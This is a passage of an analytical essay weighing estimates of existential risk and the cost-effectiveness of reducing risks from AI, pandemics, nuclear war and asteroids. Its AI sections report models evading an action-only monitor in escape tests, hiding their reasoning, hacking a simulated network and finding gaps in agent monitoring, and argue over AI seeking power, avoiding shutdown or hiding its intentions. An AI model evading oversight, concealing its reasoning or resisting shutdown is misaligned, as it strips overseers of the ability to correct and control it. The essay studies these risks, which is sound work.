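The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more serious attempt. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for persuading others. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds during the months of argument.

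Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the Institute also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The people who did this best were less worried. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, the top fifth of the superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, and the top fifth of the AI experts gave 0.24%, though that was only five people. She notes that the superforecasters' advantage was in predicting one another, and plausibly suggests that this may be because they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

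The experts' estimates have problems too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who work on a danger are also likely to think it is large.

The format of the question can affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents. When the Institute surveyed members of the public, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect on people used to probabilities. That is likely, but even a much smaller effect could change estimates by a factor of ten.

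The largest survey covers only AI. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one question, which 1,321 of them answered, about how likely future progress in AI is to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and serious disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that researchers received several versions of the question. The median was 10% for one version and 5% for the others. This wording has no deadline and includes disempowerment, so the 5% isn't directly comparable with the tournament's figures for 2100.

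People who build AI are not necessarily experts on its dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. This partly explains why they disagree, but it doesn't show who is right. Reading about the risk may inform people, or people who are already worried may read more about it. Self-selection can be strong. When organisers asked the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard a similar question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

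*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 language models. The middle 90% of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. These estimates are weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing.

In late 2025, groups at MIT surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if business continues as usual. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, catastrophic harm here means over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy by 2030. Cybercrime losses in one bad year could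 meet that definition, so the study provides very little evidence about existential risk.

The other panel's estimates are more relevant. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. They gave 2% if progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. With rapid progress, they gave 15% for a catastrophe of that size from any cause. AI experts in the 2022 tournament thought extinction a quarter as likely as catastrophe (3% against 12%). Applying that ratio to the 2026 estimates for AI gives a rough chance of extinction of 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress.

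Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus give similar estimates. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 their average estimate of the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

### How well the forecasters have done so far

The Forecasting Research Institute included short-range questions in the tournament so that it could later check whose forecasts were better. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that the current trend would continue. Forecasters' short-range accuracy was also not significantly correlated with their views on long-range risk, so the results give no reason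 to prefer the experts' 6% to the superforecasters' 1%, or the reverse.

On AI, however, both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

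This at least partly undermines the superforecasters' low figure for AI. Hadshar gives separate figures for the 78 superforecasters who also answered a survey after the tournament. In the tournament, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. The later survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. On that assumption, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%. Anyone who held both views would have to give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%, because a higher probability multiplied by 1% would exceed 0.225%. These are medians, so no single person may have held both views. Still, a probability that low is hard to defend after the progress of 2025 and 2026. A superforecaster who raised it and changed nothing else would move towards 1% for extinction. The AI experts' figure on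 the same assumption was 6%, so most of the disagreement would remain.

### From catastrophe to extinction

The superforecasters' medians for 2100 also show how far apart catastrophe and extinction are.

| Hazard | Over 10% of people die | Fewer than 5,000 survive | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
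| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and the like | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 1 in 12 |

The last column divides one median by another, so it is only a rough guide. The gap exists mainly because a disaster that killed 99.99% of the roughly eight billion people alive would still leave 800,000 survivors, 160 times the tournament's threshold. People live in very different environments, many of them remote, and survivors can adapt to a threat once they understand it.

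An existential catastrophe could also leave survivors. If 800,000 people survived but never rebuilt anything like civilisation, the loss might be about as bad as extinction. Disasters can also compound one another. ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests that a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to organise a mission to deflect an asteroid. The extinction column therefore gives a minimum for existential risk. Nobody has good evidence about how much to add, because nobody has observed a global collapse, let alone a failure to recover from one.

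### Nuclear weapons

The world had about 12,500 nuclear warheads in 2023, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s. Russia held 5,889 of them and the United States 5,244. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that the risk of war is still high because of growing tension between the nuclear powers, new technology that could upset the balance between them, and the non-renewal of treaties such as New START, the agreement on US and Russian arsenals that expired in February 2026.

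The worst effects of nuclear war would come from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues had earlier predicted much less soot and milder effects. Even under the higher estimate, around three billion people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, which is in line with the estimates from Ord (1 in 1,000) and the superforecasters (0.074%). The tournament's experts gave a higher estimate of 0.55%.

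Nuclear war is thus one of the most likely global catastrophes, but it is fairly unlikely to cause an existential one. Five billion deaths would be reason enough to prevent it, without appealing to the far future.

### Engineered pathogens

ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could cause human extinction. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases from Europe killed about 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, one of the worst losses on record, but some survived.

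An engineered pathogen could be worse than a natural one, because its makers could combine properties that rarely occur together in nature. For example, a "stealth" pathogen with a long incubation period could infect most of humanity before anyone noticed it. Some people might use such a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except its own members. It tried and failed to make a weapon from anthrax, but it did carry out deadly attacks with nerve agents.

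In 2024 a group of leading scientists warned of a different kind of danger and called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all existing life. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them, so they could spread through people, animals and plants at once, damaging crops and ecosystems. This possibility weakens the argument that a pathogen would always leave survivors somewhere. But nobody has made mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists who best understand the danger oppose making them.

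AI might help more people make a pathogen. The best direct test so far is fairly reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the fear that chatbots had already given untrained people a biologist's skills.

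However, the trial had 153 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The result also doesn't cover trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from advice on what to make.

Ord and the superforecasters disagree more about engineered pathogens than about any other hazard that both estimated. His estimate of 1 in 30 is over 300 times their 0.01%. The biosecurity researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the chance of extinction from an engineered agent extremely low but did not exclude it. Ord's broader definition and slightly later deadline explain some of the gap, but a factor of 300 is too large for them to explain all of it. No available evidence settles whose estimate is closer.

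### Artificial intelligence

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish two ways AI could lead to extinction. People might use AI to cause a disaster, for example with a biological weapon, or AI systems might pursue goals of their own that conflict with human survival. The usual account of the second starts from Russell's argument about badly specified objectives and adds a stage in which AI speeds up its own improvement until it is too capable for people to control.

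There is now good evidence about capabilities. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software and have checkable answers, so the figure doesn't directly show how well models could run a company or a laboratory.

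The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar jump in hacking ability. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The conditions favoured the models: nobody was defending the network, the usual safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

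AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. This stage of the argument is therefore no longer pure speculation, although a doubled rate of progress is not an intelligence explosion.

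Human oversight has weakened in some respects. Developers can often spot a bad plan by reading a model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, recent models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

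OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents also had gaps. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR described several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring. When the testing began, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It has since fixed this by extending monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

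All of these findings concern what models can do and how well people can monitor them. They provide much less evidence about what models would try to do without being told to. In the escape tests, for example, the researchers told the models to try to escape. Someone who thinks AI systems will have roughly decent goals can accept every result and still expect no takeover, although the results should make them more worried about misuse.

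### Would AI systems seek power?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given the best-known argument that they would. He argues that by 2070 it will become possible to build powerful AI agents, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Some of the unsafe agents will seek power over people, and this will grow until humanity is completely disempowered, which will be an existential catastrophe.

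In a 2021 report, Carlsmith gave the first four claims probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. These multiply to about 14%. The last two claims reduced his total to 5%.

Thorstad (2026), a philosopher and one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, disputes the middle of this argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue it. Thorstad replies that an agent may find something useful without pursuing it whatever the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A catastrophe would require AI systems to want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment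 of humanity to get it. Thorstad calls this stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that nobody has established it.

The informal case for existential risk from AI starts from misalignment, where a system's goals differ from what people want. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely. Developers have seen many small cases, such as an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and instead put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see the dry ones. But misalignment can be harmless, as in a system that cares slightly too much about green tea. He also thinks that language models understand instructions too well to make the mistakes in Russell's examples. When he gave GPT-4o Russell's cancer example, it refused to give people tumours and offered sensible moral reasons.

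The formal case comes from a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Their model contains a set of states, each with a reward, and an agent that moves between them. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values the next step compared with the present one. The average, E, is over the goals the agent might have. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options give at least as much power for most goals. They count goals by shuffling the rewards among the states.

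Suppose an agent can end up in a left room, in a right room or switched off, and that these outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six possible orders, and being switched off is best in two of them. If there were 99 alternatives to being switched off, it would be best in 1% of the orders. Turner and colleagues use this kind of counting to conclude that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

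Thorstad has three objections. First, an agent that avoids shutdown, or keeps its options open, need not want to disempower anyone, and might want the extra power to save whales. Second, the counting can give silly results. If designers replaced the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep for ever, the theorem would imply that most goals favour going there. Third, and most importantly, the number of possible goals doesn't show which goals a trained system will have. Thorstad's example is that there are far more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but this doesn't make him likely to harm her.

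The objections to the theorem are convincing. The theorem shows that a randomly chosen goal would often favour avoiding shutdown, but developers don't choose goals at random. The objection to the informal argument is weaker. GPT-4o is an old model, and a model's answer in a conversation is poor evidence of what a more capable agent would do during a long task with little supervision. As Ord pointed out in his talk, knowing what people value is different from caring about it. The findings on monitoring weaken this objection further, because a model that can control what its reasoning shows gives less reliable evidence about its goals.

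Thorstad also sets a high standard by asking whether the arguments establish that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek catastrophic power. The first premise of the longtermist argument needs only a modest probability that some of them do. Dividing Carlsmith's 5% by fifty still leaves 0.1%. But the result of a long chain of probabilities is very sensitive to changes in its steps. Halving each of Carlsmith's six steps divides the total by 64, to about 0.08%. A reader who finds Thorstad persuasive should therefore have a much lower estimate than Carlsmith's, but has no reason to go to zero. Thorstad's objections also do not apply to catastrophes caused by human misuse.

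Forecasters' more common doubts are practical. Participants in the tournament argued that killing people in remote places would be difficult and would bring an AI system little benefit, and that humans would defend themselves. Some experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt strict rules before a very large one could happen. The reply is that an AI system, unlike a virus or a nuclear winter, could respond to what survivors do, and that a capable one might hide its intentions until resistance was useless. This is presumably why the forecasters gave AI by far the highest ratio of extinctions to catastrophes. But this argument is about systems that don't exist yet, and no present experiment can confirm it.

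Some critics also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Those cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* mention discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Swoboda and colleagues examine the objection and find no evidence for some critics' suggestion that concern about extinction caused the surge of investment in AI. The objection concerns how people spend their time and attention, so even if it is correct, it doesn't change the probability of extinction.

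### How much risk the argument needs

Greaves and MacAskill assume only a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century. The superforecasters' median was nearly four times as high, even though they underestimated AI progress, and the AI experts' was thirty times as high. Of the groups above, only the top fifth of the superforecasters gave a lower figure, and theirs was only slightly lower, at 0.088%. The 0.1% figure is therefore cautious by the standard of informed opinion. Ord's 1 in 10 is harder to support. One version of the question to AI researchers produced a median of 10%, but the other expert medians here for extinction from AI are 5% or lower.

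Some individuals give far lower estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's as below 0.01%, and Hadshar lists one by Fodor of 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000, by 2120. The surveys can't prove these estimates wrong, because they collect opinions about something that has never happened.

But the argument can still hold if the risk is much lower than 0.1%. To do ten times as much good as bednets when 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, a billion dollars must lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 40 million. Greaves and MacAskill's numbers imply that a billion dollars would remove about 1% of the risk from AI. If that is right, a total risk of 1 in 400,000 would be enough, and even Fodor's estimate is twice that. Anyone who accepts Fodor's estimate but rejects the argument would have to dispute the 1% or the 10¹⁴.

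## Can society significantly reduce the risks?

The second premise, in Greaves and Tarsney's wording, is that society could do things "to significantly reduce these risks". Ord expects humanity's efforts to roughly halve the total risk, from about one in three to one in six. Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on how much risk each dollar removes, so a much smaller reduction is enough if it is cheap. In their numerical examples, they assume that efforts to reduce the risks remove 5% of the risk from asteroids, 1% of the risk from pandemics and 1% of the risk from AI.

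### Asteroids

Asteroids are a natural risk, so they are only indirect evidence for a premise about technology, but they are useful because people can measure more of the risk than they can with technological threats. Astronomers can count large asteroids and follow their orbits, and the record of past impacts shows roughly how often one hits the Earth.

In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey to look for large objects that might hit Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across. It had also searched 99% of the sky for asteroids at least 10 km across, the size of the one that scientists think wiped out the dinosaurs.

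Without the survey's results, the chance of a 10 km impact in the next century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would remove 5% of that danger because people could try to deflect the asteroid or build bunkers and store food. Multiplying the three numbers gives a reduction in extinction risk of about 1 in 3 billion. Dividing by the cost gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100.

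These assumptions come from Newberry (2021), *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, and he acknowledges that two of them are weak. Scientists disagree about whether even a 10 km asteroid could kill everyone, and the 5% is a placeholder because nobody has ever averted an impact. He says little about deflection, partly because the details might be misused.

Newberry also puts the total cost of the search at about $600 million, which would cut the effect per $100 to about a ninth. For 10 km asteroids, though, $71 million is probably the better figure. Coefficient Giving quotes a NASA statement from around 2011 that astronomers had probably found all of these asteroids, so later spending must have gone mostly on other things.

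The search has lowered the estimated chance of a 10 km asteroid impact this century to about 1 in 150 million. Extrapolating from past costs, Newberry estimates that completing the search would take at most another $1.2 billion. With the same 1% and 5%, that spending would reduce extinction risk by 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per $100, about 1,700 times less than Spaceguard achieved. Newberry's own figure for the same work is 2,000 times higher, because he treats 1 in 150 million as the chance of extinction and assumes that the work would remove all of it. Greaves and MacAskill treat it as the chance of a collision, which makes more sense because the earlier figure of 1 in 1.5 million was also for collisions.

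Asteroid detection looks less cost-effective if one ignores extinction. An asteroid between 1 and 10 km across might kill a quarter of humanity, and the chance of an impact was about 1 in 5,000 per century. On Newberry's figures, the search has saved an expected one life for every $31,600 spent. That is good value by the standards of rich governments, but roughly six to eight times what it costs to save a life with bednets.

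### Pandemics

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimate the risk of extinction from engineered diseases in three ways. The simplest uses the 2% median from the 2008 Oxford conference survey, which they consider unreliable.

Their second model starts from research that makes viruses more transmissible or more lethal in order to study them. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, had estimated that accidents in such research in the United States have between a 0.002% and a 0.1% chance of starting a global pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to allow for deliberate misuse, and multiply by four because they assume that a quarter of the research is American, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then guess that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary,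 and arrive at a risk of between 1 in 625,000 and 1 in 12,500 per century.

The third model extrapolates from past attacks and wars. Their casualties roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an event kills more than N people is N^(−a), for some fixed a. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, a is about 0.5. The share of attacks that would kill more than five billion people is then (5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000. With one attack a year, and a 10% chance that humanity would never recover from so many deaths, the risk is about 1 in 7,000 per century. A similar calculation for biological warfare, with a = 0.41, gives 1 in 20,000.

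The estimate for terrorism extrapolates a very long way, from attacks with at most thousands of casualties to one with billions. If a were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be nine times lower. A power law fitted to past events also leaves out the main reason for concern, which is that new technology may make such weapons easier to build.

Greaves and MacAskill exclude the survey and average the other two models to get a risk of about 1 in 22,000 per century. They use the geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product) because an ordinary average would mostly reflect the highest estimate. One can reproduce their figure by adding the third model's two risks, taking the geometric mean of the second model's range, and then taking the geometric mean of those two results.

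The World Bank estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years, and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend this to a century, at a cost of about $250 billion. They assume a reduction of only 1% for existential risks, because anyone who wanted to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to get past medical defences. Reducing a 1-in-22,000 risk by 1% for $250 billion lowers it by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100 spent.

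This estimate may well be too pessimistic. According to Greaves and MacAskill, $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of the likely cost, and better health systems are a very general measure, not designed to prevent extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest more specific measures, such as contingency plans for the worst pandemics and tests that can detect an unknown pathogen, but they do not estimate what these would achieve.

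They also repeat their calculation with a discount rate of 1% to 5%, which removes most of the value of distant generations. On the survey's estimate of the risk, saving a year of life through better health systems still costs between $770 and $52,000, which is competitive with medical spending in rich countries. On the other two models it costs between $110,000 and $16 million, so ordinary healthcare is better value. The case for this programme as a way to prevent extinction therefore depends on the value of the far future, given the risk estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use.

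### Artificial intelligence

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the total risk is 0.1%, that spending would reduce it by 0.001 percentage points, or a probability of 10⁻¹² per $100. The money would pay for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, and for policy work to help countries and companies cooperate. They concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such estimates. They are optimistic mainly because the field is neglected. In 2021 they could find only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it was spending under $30 million a year.

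The table compares the three cases. The third column gives the risk of extinction (for AI, of any existential catastrophe) over a century if nobody does the work.

| Work | Cost | Risk without it | Share removed | Risk reduction per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard to 2012 | $71 million | 1 in 150 million | 5% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Finding the remaining 10 km asteroids | $1.2 billion | 1 in 15 billion | 5% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
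| Better health systems | $250 billion | 1 in 22,000 | 1% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| AI safety and policy | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

Work on AI risk is estimated to be about 5,500 times as cost-effective as spending on health systems. A factor of 22 comes from AI's higher risk, and a factor of 250 comes from the assumption that removing 1% of the risk costs $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics. Most of AI's advantage therefore depends on the cost assumption, which has no data behind it.

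The argument for reducing AI risk can hold even if the cost has been greatly underestimated. If removing 1% of the AI risk also cost $250 billion, each $100 would reduce the risk by 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or 1 in 25 million for each billion dollars. That is still slightly more than the 1 in 40 million needed to be ten times as cost-effective as bednets when 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, while health systems and asteroid detection both fall short. But nobody has shown that the cost would not exceed $250 billion either.

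The inputs differ greatly in quality.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Cost of Spaceguard | Recorded spending |
| Chance of a 10 km impact | Past impacts and the results of the search |
| Cost of finding the remaining asteroids | Extrapolation from past costs |
| Chance that an impact causes extinction (1%) | Assumption |
| Share of asteroid risk that a warning removes (5%) | Placeholder |
| Cost of better health systems | World Bank estimate, extended to a century |
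| Risk of extinction from a pandemic | Data on laboratories, attacks and wars, multiplied by guesses |
| Share of pandemic risk that health systems remove (1%) | Judgement |
| Risk of catastrophe from AI (0.1%) | Judgement, set below most expert estimates |
| Share of AI risk that $1 billion removes (1%) | Judgement |

Any estimate of how much a programme reduces extinction risk is a judgement, even for asteroids, where the danger is well understood. Better data on the hazards would not change this, because nobody can count the extinctions a programme has prevented. The most one can do is look at what earlier efforts achieved against the same kind of danger.

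### Arms control and biosecurity

The number of nuclear warheads fell by more than 80% between the 1980s and 2023. A war fought with smaller arsenals would probably cause a milder nuclear winter, and so be less likely to cause extinction. The reduction is weaker evidence that war itself has become less likely.

80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* describes how close the Cuban Missile Crisis came to war. American leaders had resolved to invade Cuba if anyone shot down one of their spy planes. A plane was shot down the next day, but President Kennedy consulted his advisers again and decided against invading. On a Soviet submarine, a captain who thought war had already begun ordered a nuclear attack on American ships, but a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree. A treaty that halved both arsenals would not have changed Kennedy's decision or Arkhipov's.

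Efforts to control biological weapons have a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans their development. The dates of past state programmes, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie list, make it hard to give the treaty credit. Britain, Canada and the United States had closed their programmes by 1969, the Soviet Union kept its programme until 1992, and Iraq and South Africa started new ones after 1972. The treaty may have discouraged other countries, but this is difficult to establish because there is no record of programmes that never began.

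Governments also gave the convention few resources. In 2017 its support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent body for chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives a more encouraging example. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. This shows that states can give up a military technology at an early stage. But weather control was never a large industry, and companies expect to earn far more from AI.

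Public health has had at least one complete success, the eradication of smallpox. The disease killed perhaps 500 million people in the twentieth century, and eradicating it cost less than $300 million, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. But eradication is less secure than it once was. In 2006, *The Guardian* bought segments of the virus's DNA by mail order, according to 80,000 Hours. Someone making a weapon could also try to design a virus that defeats the vaccine, a danger that natural smallpox did not pose.

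There is little evidence about general preparedness. The US government planned to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no quantitative assessment of how such spending had changed the chance of bioterrorism, biological warfare or a natural pandemic. In 2014 only a third of countries reported that they met the international standards. Private funding has grown quickly since then, though this does not yet show that the risk has fallen. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

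### AI safety since 2021

The foundation now called Coefficient Giving was spending under $30 million a year on AI risk when Greaves and MacAskill wrote. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, more than 30 times the first figure.

Other funders have grown too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 of them, whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion. This total counts some money twice, because some funders give through others, and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Governments also contribute, but on a smaller scale. The British government's AI Security Institute runs an international fund for alignment research that has raised £27 million and announced its first 60 grants.

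Much of this money has not yet produced any research. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation called Resolution. Another grant, of more than $70 million, pays for two years of work at Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Coefficient Giving also reports having more promising projects than people to work on them, which limits how quickly extra money can help.

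Making grants quickly may also have drawbacks, since Greaves and MacAskill's estimate was for *carefully* targeted spending. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, roughly doubled its expected giving in its main 2026 round. The head of the organisation that runs the round, quoted by Manifund, said the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. None of this shows that the grants were bad, and waiting also has drawbacks if powerful AI is only a few years away.

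Even if Greaves and MacAskill are exactly right, nobody could tell whether this spending has reduced the risk. If each billion dollars removes 1% of the risk, $1.85 billion would lower a 5% risk to about 4.9%, a change too small to show up in any survey of experts. Over the same period AI systems became much more capable, and the British institute found that leading models were becoming harder to monitor. This doesn't show that safety work has failed, because the situation might have been worse without it, but the growth in spending isn't evidence that the danger has shrunk either.

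Improvements in safeguards are easier to observe than reductions in existential risk. After METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, the company closed at least one of them, which is good evidence that outside evaluation can improve safeguards. How much such an improvement lowers the chance of a catastrophe depends on whether the monitoring would catch a model that was trying to evade it.

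Some proposals would do more than improve safeguards. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies to look for security problems before a model's release. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original donor, also supports speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, which Russell signed, would go further. These proposals will reduce the risk only if companies or governments act on them.

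Technical progress on AI safety may also be temporary, since UK AISI warns that methods that work for today's models may not work for later ones. AI safety techniques may need replacing with each generation of models, whereas the smallpox vaccine kept working until the disease was gone.

### Could the efforts backfire?

Work meant to reduce the risk might instead increase it, a possibility the calculations so far have left out. For example, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second model covers research that makes flu viruses more transmissible. The scientists who do it generally want to understand how a pandemic might start, but an accident could cause one. If the worldwide risk of such a pandemic is between 0.016% and 0.8% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is between 1.6% and 55%.

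Cremer and Kemp call this kind of danger "response risk" and think existential risk research is especially prone to it. They are most worried about emergency powers, since a threat of extinction could justify almost anything. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and it became part of the legal basis for mass surveillance. Nuclear weapons led the country to give the president alone the power to order their use. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster.

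Cremer and Kemp's main example from within the field is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom considers what would be needed to prevent disaster if some future invention let almost anyone destroy civilisation. His answer includes worldwide surveillance, possibly with everyone wearing a device that records what they do, and police who can intervene before a crime. Cremer and Kemp reply that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorism in the United States. The powerful states and companies that would run such a system are often also developing the dangerous technologies.

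This objection is strong against Bostrom's proposal but much weaker against the three cases above, because a telescope survey or a better hospital system gives nobody emergency powers. A permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, so anyone who accepts the standard argument has to count the risk of creating one against a policy. They might still underestimate that risk, especially if they would hold the power themselves.

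Cremer and Kemp propose democratic control, with citizens' assemblies deciding which risks are worth taking. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements and that ordinary voters are often more cautious than their governments. This would be a useful check on extreme measures, but it may not lead to enough prevention because, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out, most policymakers answer mainly to people alive now.

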